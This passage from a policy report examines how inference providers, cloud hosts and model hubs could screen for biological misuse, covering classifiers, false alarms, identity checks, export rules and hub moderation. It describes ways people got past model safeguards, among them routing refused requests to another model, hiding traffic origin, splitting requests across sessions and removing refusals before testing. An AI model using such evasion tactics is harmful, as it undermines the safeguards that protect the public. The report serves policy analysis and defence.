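Anthropic does not release its classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of the method for security reasons, so a small host would probably start with an open classifier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University organised with Mozilla, compares several and reports that developers often struggle to find one with the behaviour, speed and accuracy they need. Among those compared, MD-Judge handles only English and sorts text into very broad types of harm, and Beaver-Dam-7B has categories ranging from animal abuse to terrorism. Such a filter may well recognise an open threat, but it is less likely to tell a dangerous question about a virus from an ordinary one.

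*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that open classifiers of incoming requests, such as Shieldstral, did not stop biological misuse in tests. The tests covered only this layer, and the post says it is not a verdict on the complete systems at the big laboratories. But a small host that installs an open input filter and does nothing else has only that layer.

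Keyword lists cost even less to run, but they are imprecise. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports the results of running a keyword filter, designed for cleaning training data, on CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus research papers. The mildest setting removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. A provider that screened requests with such a list would face a similar choice between missing most dangerous requests and blocking a large share of virology requests.

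*BioShield* (2026), a research system, has a more specialised design, with one scanner before the model and another after it. The first adds up risk over several turns of a conversation, and the second can rewrite an answer to remove usable detail. A small host does not currently seem able to download a biology classifier with published results close to Anthropic's, so a duty to screen would achieve little unless somebody built and shared one.

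### Why most alarms are false

A classifier that is right nearly all the time still produces mostly false alarms when real cases are very rare. In a hypothetical example, a large provider receives 10 million biology requests a day, and one in a million is malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

- Malicious requests: 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10
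- Malicious requests flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one flag in 1,050 marks a malicious request. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the provider would need roughly a hundred people working eight-hour days. Catching every malicious request would add only half a true flag a day, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce the review work by nine tenths. A small provider with 10,000 biology requests a day would have ten false flags daily and about one malicious request every hundred days, so its staff would soon come to expect every flag to be false.

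The 0.1% rate may also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology, and they note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. If biology made up 5% of the traffic and accounted for every refusal, the refusal rate on biology would be 1%, and the provider in the example would have 100,000 false flags a day.

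Counting flags by account shortens the list that reviewers must check. Suppose that the ten malicious requests all come from one person and the rest come from 200,000 people who send 50 each. If the classifier's errors fell at random, reviewers who looked only at accounts with three or more flags in a day would almost certainly see the malicious account, along with about four innocent ones. In practice, a virologist who sets off the filter once will set it off again, because all of that person's work resembles what the filter is designed to detect. The real list would therefore be longer than five accounts, and many of them would belong to legitimate pathogen researchers.

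A duty on hosts could reasonably treat refusing a request differently from reporting a user to the police. A wrongful refusal annoys a scientist, who can rephrase the question or apply for special access, and a provider can tolerate ten thousand of them in ten million requests. A wrongful report to the police is much worse, so a provider should report a user only after a person has read the exchanges and looked at the account.

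### What monitoring has found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological work done with its models that the company considered concerning. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

The first case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute planned to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Anthropic's investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that stored no content. Its developer had also set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the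 operator returned within days.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for several weeks to plan work on how a highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models block such requests, so the work took place only on two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judged that the two models gave mostly clerical help and limited uplift.

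The classifier did not stop the other three. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a reseller's customer on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Claude answered because the proposal was about weakening the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, in projects with mainly medical aims and state support. Anthropic says its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

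Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account. A separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are better evidence of what a provider can detect than of a coming attack.

The cases suggest that the filter and the account review find different things. In the chikungunya case, a blocked request led investigators to a whole network. In the toxin cases, the individual requests looked acceptable, but the accounts were suspicious for other reasons, such as hiding their location. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard for advanced biology, because nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from technical questions that have both good and bad uses. It wants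 to combine filters with checks on who the customer is.

The most important detail for host duties may be that one company's screening moved the request to a competitor's model. The bird flu researcher also settled for weaker models when the strong ones refused. Someone in that position could now use a capable open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.5, through any provider that runs it without a biology filter. A duty on all inference providers would close that route, at least in the countries that adopted it.

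### What hosts of open models do now

Providers commonly have acceptable-use terms that forbid work on weapons. These terms give a provider grounds for closing an account but no way to detect violations.

Large cloud companies already have much of the necessary technology. Ansari reviewed evidence from four large vendors and found that 15 of the 20 control mechanisms in the survey already have a commercial technical basis in production. The rating means only that the technology is available, not that it is used, and Ansari warns that it holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very capable. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, lets customers configure content filters, so a host duty would have to set a minimum for biology that customers could not switch off.

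Specialised providers, which mostly run open-weight models for developers, have published much less, and none seems to have released detection or refusal rates for biology. Some of their customers choose an open model to avoid restrictions, so a provider that added a strict filter by itself would probably lose them to one that did not. Voluntary screening is therefore unlikely to spread, and a uniform legal rule has some appeal, even for providers who would like to screen.

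*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, compares how often models refuse dangerous biological questions. The least cautious model refused under 10% and the most cautious almost 100%. The most cautious open-weight model refused less than half. If a provider hosts such a model without its own filter, a customer who asks a dangerous question will get an answer more than half the time.

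Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how different hosts treat the same dangerous request to the same model. Such a test should be feasible, because researchers already compare hosts in other ways. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent repeated identical requests to third-party services running open-weight models, estimated from the replies how far each service departed from a reference, and found differences between routes to the models. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), such differences can arise when a provider compresses a model, trains it further, rewrites the customer's prompt or adds a safety layer without changing the model's name. A regulator could use the same approach with a private set of biology questions, and any large difference between two hosts of one model would come from the hosts.

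Such a test would show whether a host blocks dangerous requests, but not which safeguard blocked them. LatchBio had this problem with the closed providers, where every kind of refusal looks the same to the customer. The overall result is probably what matters for a legal duty, but a host whose blocks all came from the model's own refusals could lose its protection when it switched models.

### Where screening fails

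Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers immediately. A classifier can still check and refuse an exchange in transit, but the provider cannot review it later. The chikungunya platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered such terms. Anthropic now considers some retention necessary for serving advanced biology safely. One compromise would be to keep only flagged exchanges. At the measured flag rate of 0.05%, the provider would still delete 9,995 of every 10,000 exchanges, but it would have no record of a project whose separate steps all looked innocent.

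**Encrypted workloads.** Some cloud machines encrypt data while processing it, so the company that owns them cannot read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The provider can build a classifier into the protected part of the machine to block requests, but human reviewers outside cannot read flagged text unless the customer agrees to release it. Customers who run their own software on an encrypted machine can leave the classifier out.

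The Frontier Model Forum warns in its taxonomy that a user can divide a malicious request into innocent steps or spread it over several accounts. Anthropic saw the first tactic in a hacking case, where Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user but did less well when the same person split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A scanner that follows a whole conversation, such as BioShield's, would help within that conversation, but it would not detect a project divided among three providers. Anthropic shared its findings with other laboratories, and such warnings would help a little, but a provider must notice something before it can warn the others.

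**Biological tools.** A protein or genome model usually takes a sequence as input, which a classifier trained on sentences can't interpret. The *Biosecurity Agent* toolkit excludes sequence models from its scope, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy, developers had only theorised about detecting misuse of such tools as of mid-2025. A host could compare sequences with a list of known dangerous organisms, which would catch close copies but miss a new design unlike anything on it. Legitimate work at any vaccine laboratory would also match the list every day.

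Agents complicate screening further, because a chatbot can now call a biological tool and interpret its output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that testing either part alone would miss. If different hosts run the two parts, the chatbot's provider sees the conversation but the tool's host sees only the sequence. Chan and colleagues call for safeguards on the whole system in such cases, which is hard to arrange when no single company runs it. For the tools, the taxonomy notes that access controls are already widely used.

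## Identity checks, resellers and rented machines

Filters cannot tell a vaccine researcher from somebody planning harm when both type the same words. Customer verification is meant to make up for this by supplying evidence from outside the conversation, which is harder to fake than a typed claim to work at a hospital. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Immunology students learn the answer, but the question could also be one step in a dangerous project.

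### How a biologist gets past the filter

Wybitul proposes that a provider refuse such in-between questions by default and answer them for people who have passed a check. With the help of biologists, the provider would sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk and decide what a customer must show to get answers in each.

| Risk | Example | What the customer supplies | What the provider checks it against |
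|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic biology | Nothing | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | An identity document or a researcher's profile | A commercial identity service, or ORCID, a register of researchers |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Proof of authorisation to handle dangerous pathogens | The records of the body that issued it |

Suppose a university virologist asks a hosted model the antibody question. A classifier identifies the subject, but her account has no clearance for it, so she gets a message naming the document she needs. She uploads her biosafety authorisation, the provider confirms it with the issuing body, and from then on the model answers her questions in that category. In return, the provider might keep a fuller log of her requests. If the classifier can't clearly categorise a question, Wybitul suggests letting the model write the answer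 and reviewing it before it is sent.

Passing an identity check at the moderate level is little evidence of a person's intentions. Wybitul expects such a check mainly to deter people and to leave a trail for investigators after an incident. An ORCID profile is weaker still, since anyone can open one, and it is evidence of a scientific career only if an employer has confirmed the entries.

Identity checks have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. The hypothetical provider in the previous section had 200,000 biology customers, so checking all of them would cost less than $400,000, while reviewing its ten thousand false flags a day took about a hundred people. Checks help with false alarms because a virologist who would set off a plain filter every week needs to be verified only once. Checking biosafety documents from many countries would cost much more per person, and Wybitul gives no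 figure for it.

Wybitul estimates the inconvenience by imagining a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. Based on Anthropic's published data on Claude usage, this would affect 0.85% of queries. Wybitul thinks providers would accept this, because an earlier set of classifiers wrongly refused around 0.5%. The comparison is less favorable now that Anthropic's newest design refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, although a verification request is less of a nuisance than a refusal. The share of queries affected would also be far higher at a host whose customers are mostly biotechnology firms.

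A provider has to recognise which category a request falls into before it can ask for the matching credentials. A developer could train separate models with and without the sensitive knowledge, which Wybitul considers impractical, or confine that knowledge to a removable part of one model, which nobody has yet shown to work for this purpose. Both methods change how a model is trained, so they are of little use to a company that hosts models trained by others. The host has to rely on a classifier, which has a harder task than the weapons filters described earlier because it must detect ordinary questions on sensitive subjects as well as openly dangerous ones.

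Large developers run "trusted access" programmes, in which they vet an organisation and then relax the biology filter for its staff. A small host could do the same, but it would need someone able to tell a real research institute from a fake one with a plausible website. A scientist cleared by one company would also have to start again at the next, unless the companies accepted each other's checks. A shared clearance service would spare small hosts most of this work, and they would benefit from a shared classifier for much the same reason.

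The more serious weakness is that a credential shows only where somebody works and what the employer allows. The chikungunya project that Anthropic uncovered belonged to a military research institute, whose scientists could presumably have supplied excellent credentials. To turn them away, a host would have to judge the institute and perhaps its government, and few hosting companies are equipped to do that. Verification is much better suited to stopping novices with no institution, who are also the people the weapons filters are meant to stop.

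### When a reseller stands in between

All of this assumes that the provider deals directly with the person asking, but often it does not. When a student's question reaches a model through a study aid and a reseller, all three companies on the route see the text, but only the study aid's seller has the student's account. The reseller has an account for that seller, and the inference provider has one only for the reseller. So the provider, which is best placed to run a good classifier, knows least about the person, and an identity check on its customer would identify only a respectable reseller.

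The provider can pass the duty to resellers by contract. Its terms could require a reseller to verify its customers, to make any customers who build applications verify their own users, and to attach to each request a code that stands for the end user and their clearance level. The provider's classifier reads the text and checks whether that level covers the subject. If the provider sees something alarming, it sends the code back to the reseller, which looks up the user's name. The provider could end the contract if it caught the reseller skipping the checks.

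Contracts work less well when one side has a reason not to check customers. A reseller earns money on every request and loses customers to rivals if its checks are strict. It can also move its traffic to a provider with looser terms, so a provider that wants to keep a large account has a reason not to insist on strict checks.

Rules about renting computers give legislators two models for extending the duty to resellers and other intermediaries. The first makes suppliers responsible for their resellers' compliance as well as their own. A US proposal of January 2024 would do this for cloud companies with foreign resellers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). ("KYC" is short for "know your customer", the banks' term for identity checks.) The second penalises suppliers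 for failing to ask who the customers are. A US rule of November 2026 requires companies that supply advanced chips to foreign data centres to identify the data centres' customers. If a data centre withholds the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The second model would adapt well to biology, and nobody would need to prove what the provider knew about any one person. An inference provider that could not obtain a reseller's verification records would have to treat all of that reseller's users as unverified. Its AI model would decline their in-between questions but answer everything else. Legitimate biologists would then complain to the reseller, which could fix the problem by doing the checks.

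Such a rule would force many companies to rewrite their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that under the November rule, operators may need information about their customers' customers that existing contracts may not entitle them to. A reseller would also hesitate to show its customer list to a provider that could sell to the same people directly. The code attached to each request avoids this problem because the provider learns the customer's clearance level but not their name.

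### Accounts under false names

How well these measures work depends on whether people can get accounts under false pretences, and some allegedly do so on a large scale. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak describes a report by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published after a seven-month investigation that began in April 2026. According to the report, federal investigators found cases of Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where traffic comes from, to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had warned of large-scale efforts of this kind.

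These are allegations by politicians and agencies who want tougher measures against Chinese models, but they are consistent with Anthropic's account of the chikungunya platform, whose operator hid its traffic and returned within days of a ban.

The allegations don't show that strong checks fail, because companies usually sell ordinary API accounts on the strength of an email address and a payment card. Getting such an account by fraud is far easier than getting a biosafety authorisation that the issuing body will confirm. But the alleged fraud went on at scale even though collecting enough answers to train a model takes a very large number of requests, which a provider can notice. A person who wants help with one biological project needs only one account and a modest number of conversations, so a false account used for that would be harder to find. A stolen or borrowed account would defeat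 the check altogether, because the papers behind it are real.

### What a company that rents out machines can know

On a rented machine, nobody filters the requests unless the customer chooses to. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that infrastructure providers can still use their billing and technical data to help regulators, because governments otherwise rely on what AI developers report about themselves.

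Heim and colleagues compare the role they propose for cloud providers with duties that other businesses already have. Airlines verify passengers and refuse to board some, and banks keep records and act against illicit payments. Cloud companies have legal duties over child abuse images and terrorist content. Under the proposal, a provider's records would let an official check whether a developer had reported a large training run, and link a system to a real person or firm after an incident. The provider could also refuse to run an unlicensed model, if the law required licences.

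The argument is persuasive for very large training runs, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips and those who do can be identified from their bills alone. However, Heim and colleagues say that reliably detecting training runs despite attempts at evasion is an unsolved problem. They also exclude companies that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate such services.

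The indicators that work for a giant training run won't identify someone who rents one machine to question a small model about a pathogen. The bill is small, and the machine's activity looks like that of a shop's customer-service bot. Heim and colleagues hope that encrypted machines ("confidential computing") will one day let customers prove more about their work without revealing it. A customer might then prove that a biology filter is switched on. This would take a good deal of development, and people who wanted no filter would look for a provider that didn't require the proof.

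An identity check on people who rent machines would therefore rarely prevent misuse, but it could help investigators afterwards. If police found suspicious material and a receipt for rented machines, the provider could tell them who held the account and when the machines ran.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The United States came close to requiring such checks. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a proposed rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American infrastructure providers to write and follow a customer identification programme, much as banks do, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. In practice providers would have had to ask every customer for identification, since a company can't know which customers are foreign until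 it has checked.

The providers would also have had to report transactions to the government when they knew that a foreign customer's work could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. "Knew" included being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs. The test did not consider biological capabilities, and a small model would not have met it.

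Industry lawyers complained about the breadth of the proposal. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* noted that the definition of infrastructure would include proxy services and the systems that translate web names into addresses, and that the proposal included audits and criminal penalties. The definition may not have covered inference providers, however, because it applies to services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", and a company that offers a fixed menu of models does not obviously provide that. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post, interprets the coverage more broadly, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and so has an interest in that interpretation.

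The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. The VOVE ID post, from 2026, still describes the final rule as forthcoming. The duty to report training runs came from the 2023 executive order on AI, which has been revoked. The identity checks were authorized separately by a January 2021 order, so a government that wanted to revive them would not have to start from scratch.

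### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's interim final rule on rented machines, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), was filed on 16 November in response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they are barred from importing. It lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of letting these companies train and run advanced models. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

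A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, total processing performance, is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network.

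The rule also covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived must get permission itself. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The scale of the rule puts a person running a small model far out of its reach:

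- One H100 is enough for many small models and uses 0.13% of the limit.
- A server with eight H100s, which can run most open-weight models, uses about 1%.
- A training run the size of RoseTTAFold's, at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, would take one H100 about four days at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second.
- A run the size of Kimi K2.5's, 5.8 × 10^24 operations, would take 750 such chips about 90 days at full speed, and in practice probably two or three times as long.

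A company that stayed just under the limit could in principle train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 within a year. That is a matter for export policy, and the Commerce Department may have other reasons for choosing the figure. For biology, the first three items are the ones that matter, and lowering the limit wouldn't help much. A limit low enough to include a single chip would cover almost every customer of every cloud company, and the providers still wouldn't know what those customers were running.

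The rule also depends mainly on who owns the customer, so it does not cover a misuser in Berlin or Ohio with no tie to an embargoed country, at any scale. The useful part for host duties is the chain of enquiries described above, which requires businesses to find out who is behind their direct customers.

Even that chain may not hold up in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that export law does not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026 and was waiting in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).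 The Senate's version mentions remote access for training models that can help design or acquire weapons of mass destruction. It is closer to a host duty than the rule is, but it concerns foreign customers, and a person can misuse a finished model without training anything.

### Privacy

Identity verification links a user's real name to their questions about pathogens. Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which lets staff study patterns of use without reading individual conversations. These measures solve only part of the problem. An audit trail is useful to investigators because it identifies individuals, so somebody still has to store the names.

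Splitting the information between companies seems a better answer. In the arrangement with codes, the reseller holds the names and need not store the text, while the inference provider holds flagged text without the names. A thief would have to break into both companies to link the two. A law could also require a court order, or a flag that a person has reviewed, before the companies combine their records. This protection disappears when one company does both jobs, as the large closed developers do.

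Some people have good reasons for not giving their names, such as a journalist working on a laboratory accident or a scientist who distrusts the local government. A provider can limit the harm to them by asking for identification only when it would otherwise refuse the request. Users who decline are then no worse off, because the filter would have refused them anyway. Wybitul makes this point but acknowledges that it does not extend to questions that models now answer freely. Requiring identification for those questions would make access harder for legitimate users, but this is the part of the scheme that is supposed to stop people from splitting up a dangerous project. A host duty that started with requests the filter already blocks would face less opposition, though it would also stop fewer people.

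Some countries issue no certificate that a foreign host would recognise, so a competent virologist there could fail a check that a less competent one elsewhere passes. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving such people by hand in the meantime. A large company could afford that, but a small host might refuse users from whole countries instead.

For rented machines, Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by having the provider rely mostly on data it already holds and closely watch only its very largest customers. A provider trying to find small models could not keep to either limit. It would have to inspect the software and data of ordinary customers, including hospitals and law firms, to catch a very rare misuser who could move to a machine at home. A biology duty should probably require no more of these companies than an identity check at sign-up, with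 no inspection of the software.

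## Checking, restricting and removing models on a hub

Unlike a company that rents out machines, a model hub can examine models without prying into any customer's private work, because the files it holds are public or soon will be. But once somebody has downloaded a file, the hub learns nothing more about it. A hub can therefore act against biological misuse only at upload or on the download page, and nearly everything it can do there depends on somebody having decided that a particular model is dangerous.

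### What a hub could do at each stage

| Stage | What the hub must know | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for documentation at upload | Whether the uploader has answered the questions | Nobody yet; developers describe their own models |
| Test the model, or sort it for testing | What the model can do once it no longer refuses | The hub, or an evaluator working for it or for a government |
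| Restrict downloads to verified users | Which models are on the restricted list, and who is asking | At present the developer; under a host duty, a government or an outside evaluator |
| Label the model | A test result, or the status of the parent model | Whoever ran the test |
| Remove the model after notice | That the file is the one in the notice | Whoever sends the notice, with the hub checking it |

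Documentation is the easiest thing to require. Hugging Face told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in 2024 that it already requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. But the model cards that developers write are very uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all of them had a card, 75.2% had something on safety, and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. About half (256) mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but this is a keyword count, so it would include a card that mentions biology only to say that biological risks weren't tested. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. The developer mattered far more, and Meta and Google used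 many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

Popularity evidently doesn't lead developers to write better model cards, so a hub that wants biological information would have to ask for it. It could use a form to ask developers which models theirs is derived from, whether the training data included pathogen sequences, which biology tests they ran, and whether the model could still refuse during those tests. Specific questions matter because many cards only warn that a model "may generate harmful content", which gives the next user nothing to check. The hub would still have to trust the developers' answers.

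Testing is much harder, although hubs run some automatic checks. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company Protect AI scans models on that hub for malicious code, and users can see the result before they download. Malicious code often has a recognisable form, but a dangerous ability in biology shows up only when somebody runs the model, asks it difficult questions and marks the answers.

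Hugging Face also lets developers restrict downloads by "gating" a model, so that visitors must accept its terms and hand over contact details before they get the files. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that hubs don't verify these details, so the effect may be mostly psychological. Meta went further with Llama 2 and gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. A hub can therefore limit downloads to users checked by another organisation, such as the shared clearance service that would also help small inference providers.

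A label would help honest visitors a little, but it might also help a malicious one find the right file. It would probably be most useful to inference providers, which could automatically switch on their biology filters for labelled models without testing the models themselves.

### What hubs have removed, and on what grounds

Of these stages, removal has the longest record. Gorwa and Veale, who study how platforms govern user uploads, examined cases on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a hub for image-generation models.

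In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open language model, further on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy that covered such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he disapproved of the model but that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the feature for trying it in a browser. Staff eventually blocked all access, explaining that they could find no licence or access gate that would limit the model to research.

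Hugging Face later removed models that made the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, on the stated ground that one component's licence prohibited political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company continued to host models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for one removal and no request for another.

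GitHub has faced the same difficulty of judging a tool by what people might do with it, though mostly with ordinary software. In 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program once lawyers had examined how it worked, then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such complaints. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email server. Hacking groups were already using the same weaknesses, but many security researchers were angry, partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available and partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule about attackers using its own servers to deliver malicious code. It also removed copies of DeepNude, which makes fake nude images of women, as obscene content,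 but Gorwa and Veale could still find copies there in 2023.

Civitai began with almost no moderation. By late 2023 it was scanning uploaded images automatically, and a person reviewed new images from models of real people or minors, but only if the uploader had tagged the model that way. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later banned models of real people. It gave uploaders some warning, and users organised to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media found them there and reported it in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

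In each of these cases, the hub acted on a copyright complaint, a licence, an obscenity rule or a public controversy, and did not measure what the model could do. These grounds are easier to apply than a finding about a model's abilities, but hubs still applied them inconsistently.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can check a post against the rules by reading it, but nobody can read a model's contents off its weights. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a model can contain forbidden text without anyone at the hub knowing. It can also combine facts from many harmless documents into an answer that appears in none of them. A moderator would discover either problem only by asking the model the right question.

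A model can have many uses. Gorwa and Veale describe three bases on which a hub could judge it: the use its developer intends, the misuse that has happened, or the misuse that its abilities make likely. They compare these to legal tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

For biological models, intended use is almost no help, since hardly any uploader will describe a model as a weapon. Evidence of actual misuse would come too late, if the hub heard of it at all. That leaves likely misuse, which takes the most resources to judge and which experts disagree about most.

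Hugging Face's rules mostly depend on a model's purpose and known use. Its list of restricted content in August 2023 included material that "promotes high-risk activities", with weapons development as an example alongside gambling and plagiarism. A general genome model doesn't promote any activity, so it would probably comply regardless of its capabilities. A more recent record of the rules, *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a duty on uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload, but this duty concerns child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act case by case on emerging risks, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria, process or promise of notice. The company could already use this clause against a dangerous biological model, but the uploader would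 have little idea how to contest the decision.

Platforms built for biology have more specific terms. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, forbids using its services to reconstruct "sequences of concern" or to work on biological weapons. Such terms apply to users and don't determine which models the platform should offer. No general hub seems to have publicly removed or restricted a model because of biological risk. The nearest precedent comes from developers. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how well DNA companies' screening handles AI-designed sequences.

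### Sorting 200,000 models

Hugging Face had more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale. Two years later, Özcan and colleagues found more than 200,000 for text generation alone. The text-generation figure is out of date and leaves out most biological tools, but it still shows the size of the problem.

Suppose a quick test, in which a program asks the model a private set of biology questions and marks the answers, costs $200. Suppose a thorough test costs $50,000 because testers train away the model's refusals, give it web search and have biologists mark its answers. Both prices are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published what such testing would cost a hub. Suppose also that one model in a hundred is an original and the rest are derivatives.

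| Rule | Tests | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything thoroughly | 200,000 thorough | $10 billion | Only dangers that the test does not measure |
| Capability: quick test for all, thorough test for the top 1% | 200,000 quick, 2,000 thorough | $140 million | Models that refuse the quick test |
| Ancestry: thorough test for originals only | 2,000 thorough | $100 million | Derivatives that gained ability, or hide their parent |
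| Popularity: thorough test for the 500 most downloaded | 500 thorough | $25 million | Capable models that few people use |
| Ancestry, then capability: quick test for originals, thorough test for the top 5% | 2,000 quick, 100 thorough | $5.4 million | What the capability and ancestry rules miss |

Hugging Face raised a little over $200 million in its 2023 funding round. It could not afford to test every model thoroughly, and even a quick test of every model followed by thorough tests of a few would use up most of that sum.

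Sorting models by capability fits the law's purpose best, but a hub has to run the quick test on a model before it knows what the model can do. A hub could save money by skipping small models, because it can count a model's parameters directly from the files. Özcan and colleagues report that some of the ten most-downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others, and they treat size as an imperfect guide to ability. Size is a poor guide for biology, because a size threshold would exempt RoseTTAFold and most other biological tools.

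Of the three single-criterion rules, sorting by popularity takes the least work but looks the weakest. A biological tool may have only a few hundred users because few people need it, and a single download is enough for misuse. A rule that started at 10,000 downloads would also apply too late, since people would already have downloaded the model almost 10,000 times before the hub asked anything about it. Popularity makes more sense for deciding which model cards to improve first, since many people will read the cards of popular models.

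Combining ancestry and capability reduces the cost to a few million dollars, which a large hub could afford and small hubs might share. The expert list of biological tools would add to this. The saving depends almost entirely on the hub knowing which models are originals.

### Copies, derivatives and ancestry records

Hugging Face says it uses a simple hash to check whether two models are the same. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files give the same code, and changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different one.

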